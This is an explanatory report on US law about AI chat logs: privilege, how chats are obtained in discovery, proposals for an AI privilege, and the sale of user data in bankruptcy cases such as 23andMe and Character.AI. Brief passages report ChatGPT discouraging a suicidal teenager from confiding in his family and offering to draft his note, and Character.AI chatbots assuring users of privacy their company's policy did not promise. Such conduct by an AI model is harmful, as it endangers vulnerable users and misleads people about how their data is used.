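In every decision that protected AI material, the user was preparing for a lawsuit. The woman who told ChatGPT about her diabetes while planning dinners was not, so neither protection would cover her chats, however sensitive. The same is true of the wife in a custody dispute who told ChatGPT about her drinking before anyone mentioned divorce.

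For people preparing for a lawsuit, protection depends heavily on whether a lawyer is involved. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California federal court gave the highest level of protection to prompts written by lawyers, because the prompts showed how the lawyers were thinking. Rakoff's remark about *Kovel* supports protecting prompts that a client writes at her lawyer's request, but Lanphear found no court that had endorsed the theory. *Heppner* weighs against protecting prompts that a client writes on her own in a criminal case.

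This puts a person with no lawyer in a better position than one who uses an assistant without telling her lawyer. In federal civil cases, judges have yet to settle the position of a party with a lawyer who uses an assistant on her own initiative. The text of Rule 26(b)(3) favours her, but the New York precedents that Rakoff cited do not.

A business contract helps less than the marketing may suggest. A provider's promise to keep the data confidential and not train on it would answer Rakoff's second ground, but Claude would still not be a lawyer. Orrick therefore warns non-lawyers against seeking legal advice even from a private model behind a company's firewall. The Milbank lawyers add that consumer privacy policies can govern some products sold for work, such as Claude Team and ChatGPT Pro.

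If an executive under investigation uses her employer's account, the company controls the data and any privilege in it, and may want to give her chats to the government in return for leniency. The company may also be able to read them, since Anthropic gives some corporate administrators tools for viewing employees' chats, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

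For work product, the provider's terms have mattered less so far. Dominguez Braswell assumed that the popular assistants collect user data for training and still found no automatic waiver. In *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), Spencer Fane expects a harder fight over accounts with default settings, which may let the provider keep, review or train on the prompts.

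The same survey advises litigants to keep a separate account for a lawsuit, because mixing case strategy with ordinary queries can lead to disputes over which parts are protected. Memory features make such mixing more likely. An assistant that remembers a user's worries about her case may repeat them weeks later in a chat she did not write for the lawsuit, such as one about a job application. Courts have not yet had to deal with this situation.

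A party can also lose protection by using the chats in the case. In *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters* (2025), a lawyer disclosed part of a ChatGPT transcript while questioning a witness, and a New York court ordered him to produce the whole exchange. Expert witnesses have less protection because the other side may test their methods. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut told an environmental group suing Shell to produce the prompts its expert had used to choose documents, or search for them and certify that none existed. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that the district court put the order on hold when the group objected. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge has since held that the prompts an expert's team used to select her documents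 are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record of the prompts.

### How the other side gets the chats

Most users whose chats end up in court never have a privilege dispute. The Washington Post searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, warn that police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect. The true number is therefore unknown, but it must be far higher than 12, given how many accounts OpenAI alone has opened to governments. The cases are better evidence of how chats come to light than of how often. Many of the chats came from the users' own devices, which a police officer or an opponent in a lawsuit had searched.

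Police often need no warrant because the phone's owner agrees to a search. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent when officers ask to look through their phones. The Missouri student who had asked ChatGPT about smashing windshields consented to a search. Officers suspected him of damaging 17 cars and found that he had also asked whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation.

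In civil cases, a person who sues over her health or state of mind makes her private conversations about it relevant. A boy identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, claiming that their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history and put intimate conversations from it into the public record. In one from October 2024, when he was 14, he asked what his father had meant by telling him that he would get a million-dollar settlement. He mentioned the lawsuit, but he was a confused child asking about his father, not preparing a case. By late July 2026 he had settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta. One of his lawyers said the logs did not affect how the case was resolved.

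Chats can also damage a party by showing what he was trying to hide. After months of discovery, a Michigan tire salesman let the former employer that was suing him search all his devices, which his lawyer had offered as a show of transparency. The employer found that, after the lawsuit began, he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, even under a subpoena. In August 2026 the judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information, and made him pay some of the employer's legal fees.

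A chief executive's ChatGPT records were used similarly in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in March 2026. Krafton, a South Korean video game company, had bought the studio behind the game Subnautica and had promised up to $250 million more if sales went well. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, came to regret the deal and asked ChatGPT about ways out of it. Vice Chancellor Lori Will drew on the records when she found that Krafton had broken the agreement. Neither protection easily covers this kind of business planning, even when the plan is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

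A user with a good claim must raise it before the other side reads the chats. Heppner's lawyers did this by listing the 31 documents as privileged, and the defendant in *United States v. Kim* (not Krafton's chief executive) went to the judge before OpenAI had produced anything. Recchio could object to the subpoena in *Assini* because he was a party to the case and knew about it. If the plaintiffs had instead asked OpenAI for the chats of a friend who was helping him, she would have had to rely on someone telling her in time to object.

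## Should the law create a privilege for conversations with an AI assistant?

Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection don't cover most of what people tell an AI assistant, because most of it has nothing to do with a lawyer or a lawsuit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the law to protect those conversations. He suggested an "AI privilege" on X on 5 June 2025, three weeks after a judge ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that young people in particular use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, according to Quartz. One chamber of a state legislature has since passed a bill to create such a privilege, and legal scholars disagree about whether it is needed.

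### What the proposals would protect

Whoever holds a privilege decides whether to claim it or give it up. A client holds attorney-client privilege, so her lawyer cannot hand over her letters unless she agrees. A privilege for AI conversations would also need a holder and rules about which conversations it covers.

Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, argued that conversations with AI need the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. His exceptions to that protection concern what OpenAI itself would read or report. He did not say when a court could override the privilege, which a litigant would most want to know.

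Arizona's one-sentence proposal, *House Bill 2410* (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026), would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged if she would have had a privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. The sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican who runs a small law firm, argued that people get good medical or legal advice only if they can admit what they have done wrong. He wanted the courts to work out the details, Sievers (2026) reports in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*. The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*, 2026). The Senate's judiciary committee then held it, and it died in June, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

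Others would rather make better use of existing protections. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, a 2026 task force report, urges judges not to treat a provider's standard terms as decisive. Email and cloud companies also reserve the right to process what users store and to obey legal demands, yet lawyers keep client files with them. The task force adds that although a model is very unlikely to repeat one user's prompt to a stranger, the provider may keep a log of the prompt and have to hand it over.

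Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that attorney-client privilege already covers some chats. They point out that the *Kovel* rule, which protects exchanges with a necessary helper such as an accountant, applies even when the client chose the helper herself. Under that rule, a defendant with an overworked public defender might be able to protect chats he used to organise the facts for their next meeting, even if his lawyer never told him to use an assistant. Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner might still have lost.

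In *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, Vyas (2026) proposes that when people have no lawyer, courts should protect their prompts and the assistant's replies as strongly as they protect a lawyer's opinions. As a fallback, judges could use Rule 403, which lets them exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

AI companions also invite a comparison with marriage. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, imagines a novelist whose companion has kept records of their life together for 28 years. When relatives fight him for custody of his adopted son, their lawyers subpoena the companion's maker, and thousands of other customers object that this amounts to forcing a spouse to testify. Cheong opposes letting people marry machines and suggests that the law may instead need to protect companion records because they are so sensitive. She does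 not draft a rule, so her suggestion leaves open who would hold the privilege and what the exceptions would be.

| Proposal | What it would cover | Who could claim it | Exceptions and limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Conversations with AI, as with a doctor or lawyer | Not specified | Monitoring for serious misuse, human review of grave threats, contact with parents or authorities about suicidal minors |
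| Arizona bill | Advice that would be privileged if it came from a human professional | The person seeking advice | None in the text |
| Roth and Wexler | Chats necessary for getting help from one's lawyer | The client | Chats that further a crime or fraud |
| Vyas | Prompts and replies of people who represent themselves | The litigant | Legal work on their own case |

### How American law makes a privilege

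Legislatures can create privileges by statute, and judges can develop them case by case. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, federal judges develop privileges in the light of "reason and experience", unless the Constitution, a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise. In civil cases where state law governs the claim, the state's privileges apply. Arizona's bill would therefore have helped someone in an Arizona divorce but not a defendant in a federal prosecution such as Heppner's.

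Congress chose this open wording in 1975 in place of nine specific privileges that the Supreme Court had proposed. The judges and lawyers who draft federal court rules cannot add a privilege unless Congress approves it. Their work on AI has dealt with when courts can admit evidence, not whether users can keep their chats secret. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) was considering Rule 707, which would cover machine-generated evidence that resembles expert opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the committee has decided not to advance it for now.

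The leading modern example of a judge-made privilege is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed a man while answering a call about a fight. His family sued her and asked for the notes from about 50 counselling sessions she had with a social worker after the shooting. Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over. The trial judge told jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and they awarded the family $545,000.

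The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that a privilege protected the sessions. The majority reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that a patient who feared disclosure would not speak freely. It expected courts to lose little evidence, because without the privilege patients would not make many of the damaging statements. All 50 states already had some form of the privilege. The majority also refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence in each case, since a patient has to know in advance whether her words will stay confidential.

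Six years earlier, in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, the Court had refused to create a privilege for the confidential reviews universities use to decide on tenure. Altman's comparison with a doctor also implies less protection than it seems to, because federal courts do not recognise a general doctor-patient privilege, though many states do.

### Wigmore's conditions, applied to an assistant

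John Henry Wigmore, the author of the best-known American treatise on evidence, set four conditions for a privilege. The speaker must have expected her words to stay confidential. Confidentiality must be essential to the relationship between the two parties. The community must think that relationship worth fostering. Disclosure must harm the relationship more than it helps the court reach a correct result. Judges do not have to follow this list, but it covers most of the dispute about an AI privilege.

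Many users do expect confidentiality. Judge Rakoff held that Heppner could not reasonably expect it, because Anthropic's terms let the company collect chats, train on them and disclose them to others. Roth and Wexler reply that a client need only take reasonable steps to keep her words private, and that the law does not expect her to study the technical small print. *AI Privilege* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, raises the harder problem that hiding chats from a court is difficult to justify while the company mines them for training or advertising. A credible privilege might therefore have to bar the provider from reading protected chats, by law or by design, a condition most consumer assistants would not meet today.

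There is little evidence that confidentiality is essential. Robbins points out in *Against an AI Privilege* that people already share sensitive information with services that have no privilege. The users whose health data appeared in Zaman and Hoque's study had no privilege either. But the study cannot show who held back, or who will hold back after seeing other people's chats read out in court. Justice Antonin Scalia made an objection like Robbins's in his *Jaffee* dissent, noting that psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed. The majority had the support of the therapists' profession and the law of every state, but supporters of an AI privilege have neither.

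Legislators also disagree about whether people should confide in AI. While Arizona's House was voting for a privilege, New York's legislature was considering a ban on chatbots giving legal or medical advice. Users could sue a chatbot's owner for breaking the ban, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical advice*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) reports that state bills on mental-health chatbots typically try to stop AI from providing therapy without a licensed professional's oversight. A judge looking for the kind of consensus that supported *Jaffee* would find many legislators trying to discourage the relationship that a privilege would protect.

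Whether the harm of disclosure would outweigh the benefit to justice depends on what courts would lose.

### The evidence that would disappear

If the Missouri student who smashed windshields had asked a lawyer about it afterwards instead of ChatGPT, the conversation would have been privileged. Under a rule like Arizona's, his chats might also have been privileged, and police would have lost part of their case.

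Attorney-client privilege has an exception for communications that help someone commit or cover up a crime. Roth and Wexler mention the suspect in a recent double killing in Florida, who allegedly asked ChatGPT how best to conceal the crime. They think prompts like his should "undoubtedly remain discoverable". A similar exception to an AI privilege would cover his prompts, but not those of a person who confesses and asks what sentence to expect. Kolodin argues that such a person should be able to speak freely. Supporters of a privilege can add that a richer suspect would have asked a lawyer, and the police would never have seen the conversation.

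The logs matter even more in suits against providers, because often nobody else witnessed what the assistant told the user. Sievers describes the case of a 16-year-old boy whom ChatGPT discouraged from confiding in his family and whose suicide note it offered to draft. If the privilege belonged to the user, his parents could presumably waive it on behalf of his estate and use his chats in court. They would have more trouble getting other teenagers' chats to prove that the company knew about the problem. The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting would be worse off, because they are suing over the shooter's conversations, and her representatives might refuse to release them.

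### Whom the privilege would serve

Altman called for the privilege while OpenAI was resisting demands for its users' chats. Lily Li, a privacy lawyer quoted in Mashable's *Health chatbots could pave the way for ‘AI privilege’ in court* (2026), warned against "a pure liability shield". According to the article, a company sued for misleading people about their health might use the privilege to keep its internal records and chat data out of the case. Mashable's parent company, Ziff Davis, has an interest in the question because it has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement.

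This objection is much stronger against a privilege that the provider could claim for itself than against one that only the user holds. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client. A client who sues her lawyer for bad advice cannot use the privilege to hide that advice, and the lawyer cannot claim it against her. A statute could likewise allow a user to present her own chats as evidence in a suit against her provider. It would still have to say how she could get other users' chats, perhaps in de-identified form, or providers would gain some of the protection that Li fears.

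Robbins's more basic objection is that privileges protect human relationships in which the listener owes an enforceable duty. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose her licence, and a therapist may have to warn someone a patient threatens. An AI company, by contrast, can change its terms of service. When the insurer Nippon Life accused ChatGPT of practising law without a licence, OpenAI itself replied that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". OpenAI can consistently call its product a tool and still want the law to protect users, but it then needs a reason that doesn't rely on comparing ChatGPT to a lawyer.

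Chatbots can give bad legal advice. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested 23 chatbot models on situations drawn from 65 court decisions about practising law without a licence. Their software classified 58.4% of the replies as advice that only a lawyer may give. Four attorneys read a sample and found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts and sometimes gave immigrants advice that could make them more visible to deportation officials.

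These results weigh against encouraging people to rely on chatbots, but less clearly against protecting those who already do. A privilege exists to protect the person who speaks, and courts protect even a client who confided in an impostor she reasonably believed was a lawyer. The comparison is limited because most users know that ChatGPT is not a lawyer, but they can say that they had nobody else to ask. Robbins accepts this argument about mental health, where cost and stigma keep people from therapists, but he would respond with better services and confidentiality laws.

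### Advice or search?

A woman who types "am I liable if my dog bites someone" into a search engine has no privilege. If she types it into ChatGPT and adds what her dog did yesterday, she may be asking for legal advice or writing a short story. Robbins argues that courts could not sort billions of such exchanges by purpose, and that companies and users would relabel ordinary chats to hide them. Someone might also pass embarrassing documents through an assistant to make them privileged. Existing law addresses this tactic, since an old diary does not become privileged when its owner sends it to her lawyer.

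The law on practising without a licence offers one possible line for a privilege. Anyone may give general legal information, but only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Escher and colleagues turned this distinction into a test that software could apply to nearly 27,000 responses, so it is not hopelessly vague. However, they built their questions from cases in which courts had already found a violation, whereas one real chat can move from a rash to a divorce to a recipe.

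Memory makes the boundaries of a privilege even harder to maintain. Suppose a privilege covered the woman's conversation with ChatGPT about her diabetes. The note that ChatGPT saved from it would resemble the social worker's notes in *Jaffee*, which were privileged. When ChatGPT later used the note to recommend a restaurant, the diagnosis would appear in a chat in which she sought no medical advice. A statute would have to specify whether the privilege covers a fact wherever it reappears or only in the original conversation. The Arizona bill did not address this.

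A privilege limited to a designated service could avoid much of the sorting. A provider might offer a mental-health mode in which it could not read the chats, use them for training or copy them into general memory, and the privilege would cover only that mode. Users would know in advance which chats were protected, as *Jaffee* requires. Robbins thinks such modes would be brittle, and fears that companies would market a "confidential therapist" to people who need human care. People in distress may also write in whichever chat is already open, protected or not. Even so, the case for a privilege is strongest in mental health, because the Supreme Court has already accepted that candour matters there.

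Robbins would prefer a confidentiality statute for sensitive uses such as crisis support. It would limit what providers keep and how they use it, require audits, and let a judge order disclosure in serious cases. Unlike a privilege, it would bind providers every day, not only when a dispute reached court. But users could not know in advance what a judge would decide, which is the uncertainty the Supreme Court rejected in *Jaffee*. Federal law already protects addiction-treatment records in a broadly similar way.

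### What a privilege could stop

A privilege would help most when a civil opponent wants a particular user's chats. If a mental-health privilege covered conversations with an AI assistant, the wife in a custody dispute could refuse to hand over those in which she had asked for help with her drinking. She might still have to produce them, because some states let judges set the therapist privilege aside when a parent's fitness is in question. R.K.C., the boy who sued social media companies over his mental health, would probably have lost the protection too, because patients who make their own mental state an issue in a lawsuit usually give up the privilege.

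When a demand for the conversations goes to the provider, the user may not hear of it in time to claim the privilege. Lawyers must claim it for their clients, but an AI provider would have no such duty unless the statute imposed one.

The court would have had more difficulty ordering OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs if all conversations were privileged. A privilege covering only requests for medical or legal advice would have required OpenAI to identify those requests among the 20 million logs, with no easy way to ask the users.

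Even with a privilege, police with a warrant could still take the chats. Roth and Wexler report that courts have uniformly refused to block Stored Communications Act warrants in advance on privilege grounds. On 22 June 2026, the court in *United States v. Kim* rejected Kim's attempt to stop the warrant for his ChatGPT records. A privilege can matter after the seizure, when an independent lawyer or a separate government team sets aside the protected material before investigators see the rest. An innocent user whose prompts police obtain through a reverse warrant may never know that they have a privilege to claim.

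A privilege also would not ensure that chats are erased when users delete them. Parties to a lawsuit have to preserve privileged documents along with the others, partly so that a judge can check whether the claim of privilege is valid. Even with a privilege, the order of May 2025 could have required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

A provider could also still report its users. In *United States v. Chase* (2003), a psychiatrist told the authorities about her patient's threats to kill FBI agents. The federal appeals court for the western states held that she should not have testified about them at his trial, but it did not suggest that she should have stayed silent when she feared he would act. Altman's exceptions would likewise let OpenAI report a threat. Police could act on the warning and look for other evidence, even if a jury never saw the chat.

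If a hacker stole a user's chats, a privilege would probably let her keep them out of court, but it would not stop the hacker from posting them online or sending them to her employer. If the provider were sold, the user would still hold the privilege, but it would not stop the buyer from reading her chats, training a model on them or using them to sell advertisements. If the buyer changed the terms to allow these uses, her opponents in court could argue that whatever she typed afterwards was no longer confidential.

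## What happens to users' data when a provider goes bankrupt?

A bankrupt provider can usually sell its users' conversations along with the rest of its business, and a privilege would not prevent the sale. The companion chatbot company Character.AI is attempting such a sale now. On 7 and 8 December 2026, a bankruptcy judge in Delaware will consider whether to approve it under rules that Congress wrote in 2005 with online shops' customer lists in mind.

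### How a conversation becomes an asset

An American company that cannot pay its debts usually files for bankruptcy under Chapter 7 or Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee closes the business and sells its assets. In a Chapter 11 case, the managers normally stay in charge while they reorganise the company or find a buyer. In both cases, the company's property, including whatever rights it has in its customer records, forms an estate whose value goes to creditors.

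Section 363 of the Code lets the company sell that property with a judge's approval, and judges generally defer to the company's business judgment about price and buyer. The buyer can take the assets "free and clear", meaning without most debts and claims against the old company. This matters a great deal to anyone bidding for a chatbot company that grieving families have sued. Before the auction, the company often signs an agreement with one bidder, called the stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum bid. If another bidder wins, the stalking horse may collect a fee.

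### Toysmart's customer list

The special test for customer data goes back to Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney. Its privacy policy promised never to share customers' personal information with a third party. When the shop failed in 2000, it advertised for sale its customer list, which included children's names and birthdays.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sued Toysmart. It then agreed to let the company sell the list, but only with the rest of the business and to a buyer in a related market that would keep Toysmart's promises. Dozens of state attorneys general objected that a promise never to share the data ruled out any sale. Nobody bought the list on the Commission's terms, and in January 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have it destroyed.

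Congress responded with an exception in section 363(b)(1). It applies if the company's privacy policy, on the day the bankruptcy begins, prohibits the transfer of personally identifiable information to outsiders. The company may then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a judge approves it after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court. Before approving the sale, the judge must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws, so the burden falls on those who object.

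Under section 332, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints the ombudsman. The ombudsman may have as little as seven days before the hearing, and can report on the privacy policy, what consumers are likely to gain or lose, and less harmful alternatives. The judge does not have to follow the advice.

The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information covers details such as names, email addresses and card numbers that people gave the company to get a product or service for personal, family or household use. It also covers other information linked to those details that would identify someone. A conversation log attached to an account probably qualifies, but it may not once the company has removed the names, even if a neighbour could still recognise the writer.

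### The clause that avoids the test

A company can avoid this test by reserving the right to transfer data when it sells the business, as the big providers do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's privacy policies in 2025 both listed bankruptcy among the events in which users' data might be transferred. Google's policy listed mergers, acquisitions and asset sales, and Google promised to notify users before a different privacy policy applied to their information.

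The absence of the word "bankruptcy" from Google's privacy policy would probably not help its users. The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, had warned customers since 2007 that it might sell their data with its assets, but it mentioned bankruptcy only from 2022. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of 27 June 2025, Judge Brian Walsh of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that the addition made no real difference, since a sale of the business is the same transaction inside or outside bankruptcy.

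Walsh also had to decide which of a company's statements count as its policy. The ombudsman wanted to include every promise 23andMe had made on its website, and to apply the terms in force when each customer signed up. Walsh held that only the current formal policy counts, because a court must decide quickly whether it needs an ombudsman. He acknowledged that this reading lets a company delete an awkward promise shortly before it files for bankruptcy, which the law professor Christopher Bradley calls "an invitation for mischief".

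If other judges agree, neither a provider's advertising nor anything its assistant tells users about confidentiality will trigger the test. Such assurances could still matter under consumer protection law, which forbids deceiving customers. One of the main disputes in the 23andMe case was whether a bankrupt company must obey that law when it sells data.

### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe had about 13 million customers, who had sent it saliva to learn about their ancestry and health risks. More than 80% had joined its medical research programmes. In 2023, hackers obtained the personal data of about seven million people, and the resulting legal claims were perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances.

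Seven bidders competed in a three-day auction for 23andMe's business in May 2025. Bidding opened at $52 million, and the drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. The runner-up, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the business back. TTAM then offered $305 million. 23andMe held a final round in June, which TTAM won after Regeneron did not raise its bid.

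More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mostly over privacy. 23andMe had asked Judge Walsh to rule that it needed no privacy ombudsman, but he declined. After some disagreement, the parties accepted one, and the US Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University in St. Louis. Richards could not say with certainty whether the sale complied with the company's privacy policies, and he could not rule out that it would break state law.

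His main recommendation was that 23andMe get separate, express consent from each customer before transferring her data, even if the law did not require it. Failing that, he recommended that TTAM, the buyer, be allowed to hold the data but not use a customer's data until she agreed. His third and weakest option was to tell every customer how to delete her data. He also wanted TTAM to act in customers' best interests, a duty that Walsh thought only legislators could make enforceable.

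The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *23andMe Bankruptcy*, called Richards's report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". It argued that he never explained why a sale in bankruptcy should worry customers more than an ordinary merger, which the company could have carried out a year earlier without this scrutiny. That is a fair criticism of his reading of the policy, but a weaker answer to his concern about consent, since customers might reasonably want a say in both kinds of sale.

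### Does bankruptcy override state privacy law?

California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah opposed the sale to the end. Their laws generally require a genetic-testing company to get customers' separate consent before transferring or disclosing their genetic data. 23andMe and TTAM answered that federal bankruptcy law overrode these statutes. They argued that Section 363(b)(1) mentions other laws only in the option that involves an ombudsman, so a company whose privacy policy permits the sale does not have to comply with those laws.

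Walsh called this a new question and rejected 23andMe's answer. In his view, the exception adds a requirement for companies with restrictive policies and does not exempt anyone from the other requirements. He compared two imaginary companies, one with no privacy policy and one with a policy that forbids some transfers and allows others. The first should be freer to sell because the exception doesn't apply to it, yet under 23andMe's theory only the second could ignore state law. He also imagined a state that bars businesses from selling customer data to convicted identity thieves. Under that theory, a bankrupt company with a loose policy could sell to them anyway.

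This ruling is the most useful part of the case for people who use AI assistants, because it leaves states free to restrict such sales. It doesn't bind judges elsewhere, but Walsh relied partly on a 1997 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, where Character.AI and many other companies have filed.

Users would still need a law that applies to conversations, and few states have one as specific as the genetic statutes. Richards thought the sale was less likely to break the states' general privacy and consumer health laws, because those laws make exceptions for disclosures in bankruptcy. If the Stored Communications Act covers AI assistants, its ban on disclosure might apply to a sale, but a provider could argue that users consented by accepting its privacy policy.

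### Three routes to the same owner

The states won the argument about bankruptcy law and lost the case, because the purchase agreement offered three ways to give TTAM control.

| Route | What happens to the data | Do the states' consent laws apply? | Does TTAM make extra privacy promises? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct sale | It passes to TTAM or a company TTAM chooses | This route engages them most directly | Yes |
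| Two-step share transfer | It passes to a new subsidiary of 23andMe, and TTAM buys the subsidiary | No, Walsh held | Yes |
| Reorganisation plan | It stays in 23andMe, and TTAM becomes the owner of 23andMe | No, because nothing moves | No |

23andMe chose a two-step transfer the day after the final auction. It would first create a subsidiary and sell it the business, including the genetic data, in return for a promissory note. TTAM would then buy the subsidiary's shares.

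Walsh accepted that the first step was a transfer. He held that it did not need consent because a wholly owned subsidiary is not a "third party" under California's law or, for this purpose, a "person" under the other four statutes. He reasoned that a literal reading would be absurd because a company would need every customer's consent before a new employee could open a file. None of the statutes covers the second step, because they don't regulate who owns a genetic-testing company's shares.

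Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Bernard Eskandari, California's lawyer, had told the court that "everyone knows that this is a sale of DNA to a third party". Walsh conceded that the states' complaint about form and substance was not preposterous. Together, the two steps gave TTAM control of the data without the consent that a direct sale might have required. But Walsh limited his exception to transfers that keep the business going, improve it or protect privacy, without harming customers. A provider that moved its conversation logs into a subsidiary so that a data broker could buy the subsidiary would have trouble qualifying.

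The third route, a reorganisation plan, would be harder to challenge. Creditors vote on how to restructure the company, and a buyer can receive its shares while the data stays with the company. Walsh thought this would have taken several months and cost 23andMe perhaps $20 million, without TTAM's additional promises. A major reason he refused to impose Richards's consent requirement was that he expected the parties to switch to a plan instead of asking customers. He also thought that customers would hardly understand why they were being asked, since they would deal with the same staff under the same policy, and that TTAM might abandon the purchase.

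A bankruptcy can give a new owner control of users' data even if the data is not sold. iRobot makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, some of which map the homes they clean. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 with a plan already agreed, and in January 2026 Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots and held its debt, became its owner. Control of the maps passed to a company in another country without iRobot having to transfer them.

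### What customers of 23andMe got

TTAM kept 23andMe's privacy policy and promised always to let customers delete their data or leave the research programme. It agreed not to share personal information with insurers, to obey privacy laws that might not apply to a non-profit, and to accept limits on future sales and mergers. It also promised two years of identity-theft monitoring and planned an independent privacy board. Missouri's attorney general, whose state had dropped its opposition, credited the states with securing these protections. Walsh agreed that the commitments would leave many customers better protected than before, though he noted disagreement about how effective some of them were.

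About 1.9 million people deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing. If the 13 million counted at the hearing were those who remained, roughly one customer in eight had left. That response is large by the standards of privacy notices, but it followed months of news coverage and public attention from state officials, so it is a poor guide to how many users of a little-known assistant would do the same. Walsh recognised that some customers who might object could not delete anything, because they had lost their passwords, ignored their email or died.

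California appealed, but US District Judge Matthew Schelp refused to block the sale and doubted whether the state had standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, also refused to block it. The last pause on the sale expired early on 12 July 2025, according to 23andMe's law firm, Paul, Weiss. California dropped its appeal in August.

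Under section 363(m), an appeal generally cannot undo a sale once a good-faith buyer has completed it, unless a court had paused the sale. Walsh gave the states ten days to seek a pause instead of the usual 14, because 23andMe was losing money every day. In that time, an ordinary user would need to find a lawyer, establish a right to appeal and persuade a judge to pause the sale.

The bankruptcy has also limited what California can recover for the 2023 hack. In July 2026 Walsh ruled that 23andMe's reorganisation plan, which dealt with the old company after the sale, barred the state from seeking damages from that company. California could still ask for non-monetary remedies, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026).

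The victims of the hack had conflicting interests in the sale. They were among the main creditors, and apart from some insurance, the business was the only obvious source of money to pay them. A stricter privacy condition might have protected their genetic data but reduced their compensation. An ombudsman cannot remove that conflict, but a judge is more likely to see it when someone has the job of raising privacy concerns.

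Walsh knew of only one earlier section 363 sale of genetic data, by the testing company Invitae in 2024. No one objected to that sale on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which have posed as friends, lovers or therapists. Its 12 million monthly users typically spend two hours a day with them. At least seven families have sued over suicides or other harm they blame on the chatbots. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and had already arranged for Disney to license some of its technology.

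Character.AI's privacy policy permits transfers of personal information if the company is sold. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. Users who asked a chatbot whether their conversations were private could get the reply "I respect your privacy, and I won't share anything from our conversation".

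Judge Brendan Shannon at first encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman without requiring one, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). He ordered the appointment after the states pressed for it. By 18 November the US Trustee had selected Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's attorney general in *Keeping Kids Safe*. That left her less than three weeks before the sale hearing, whereas Richards had taken six weeks to report on 23andMe.

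Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as the opening bidder for its platform. The first agreement, for $10 million in cash, neither required the bidder to keep the existing privacy protections nor restricted what it could do with the data, Hong (2026) found in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Character.AI also asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but Shannon made it disclose that the backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

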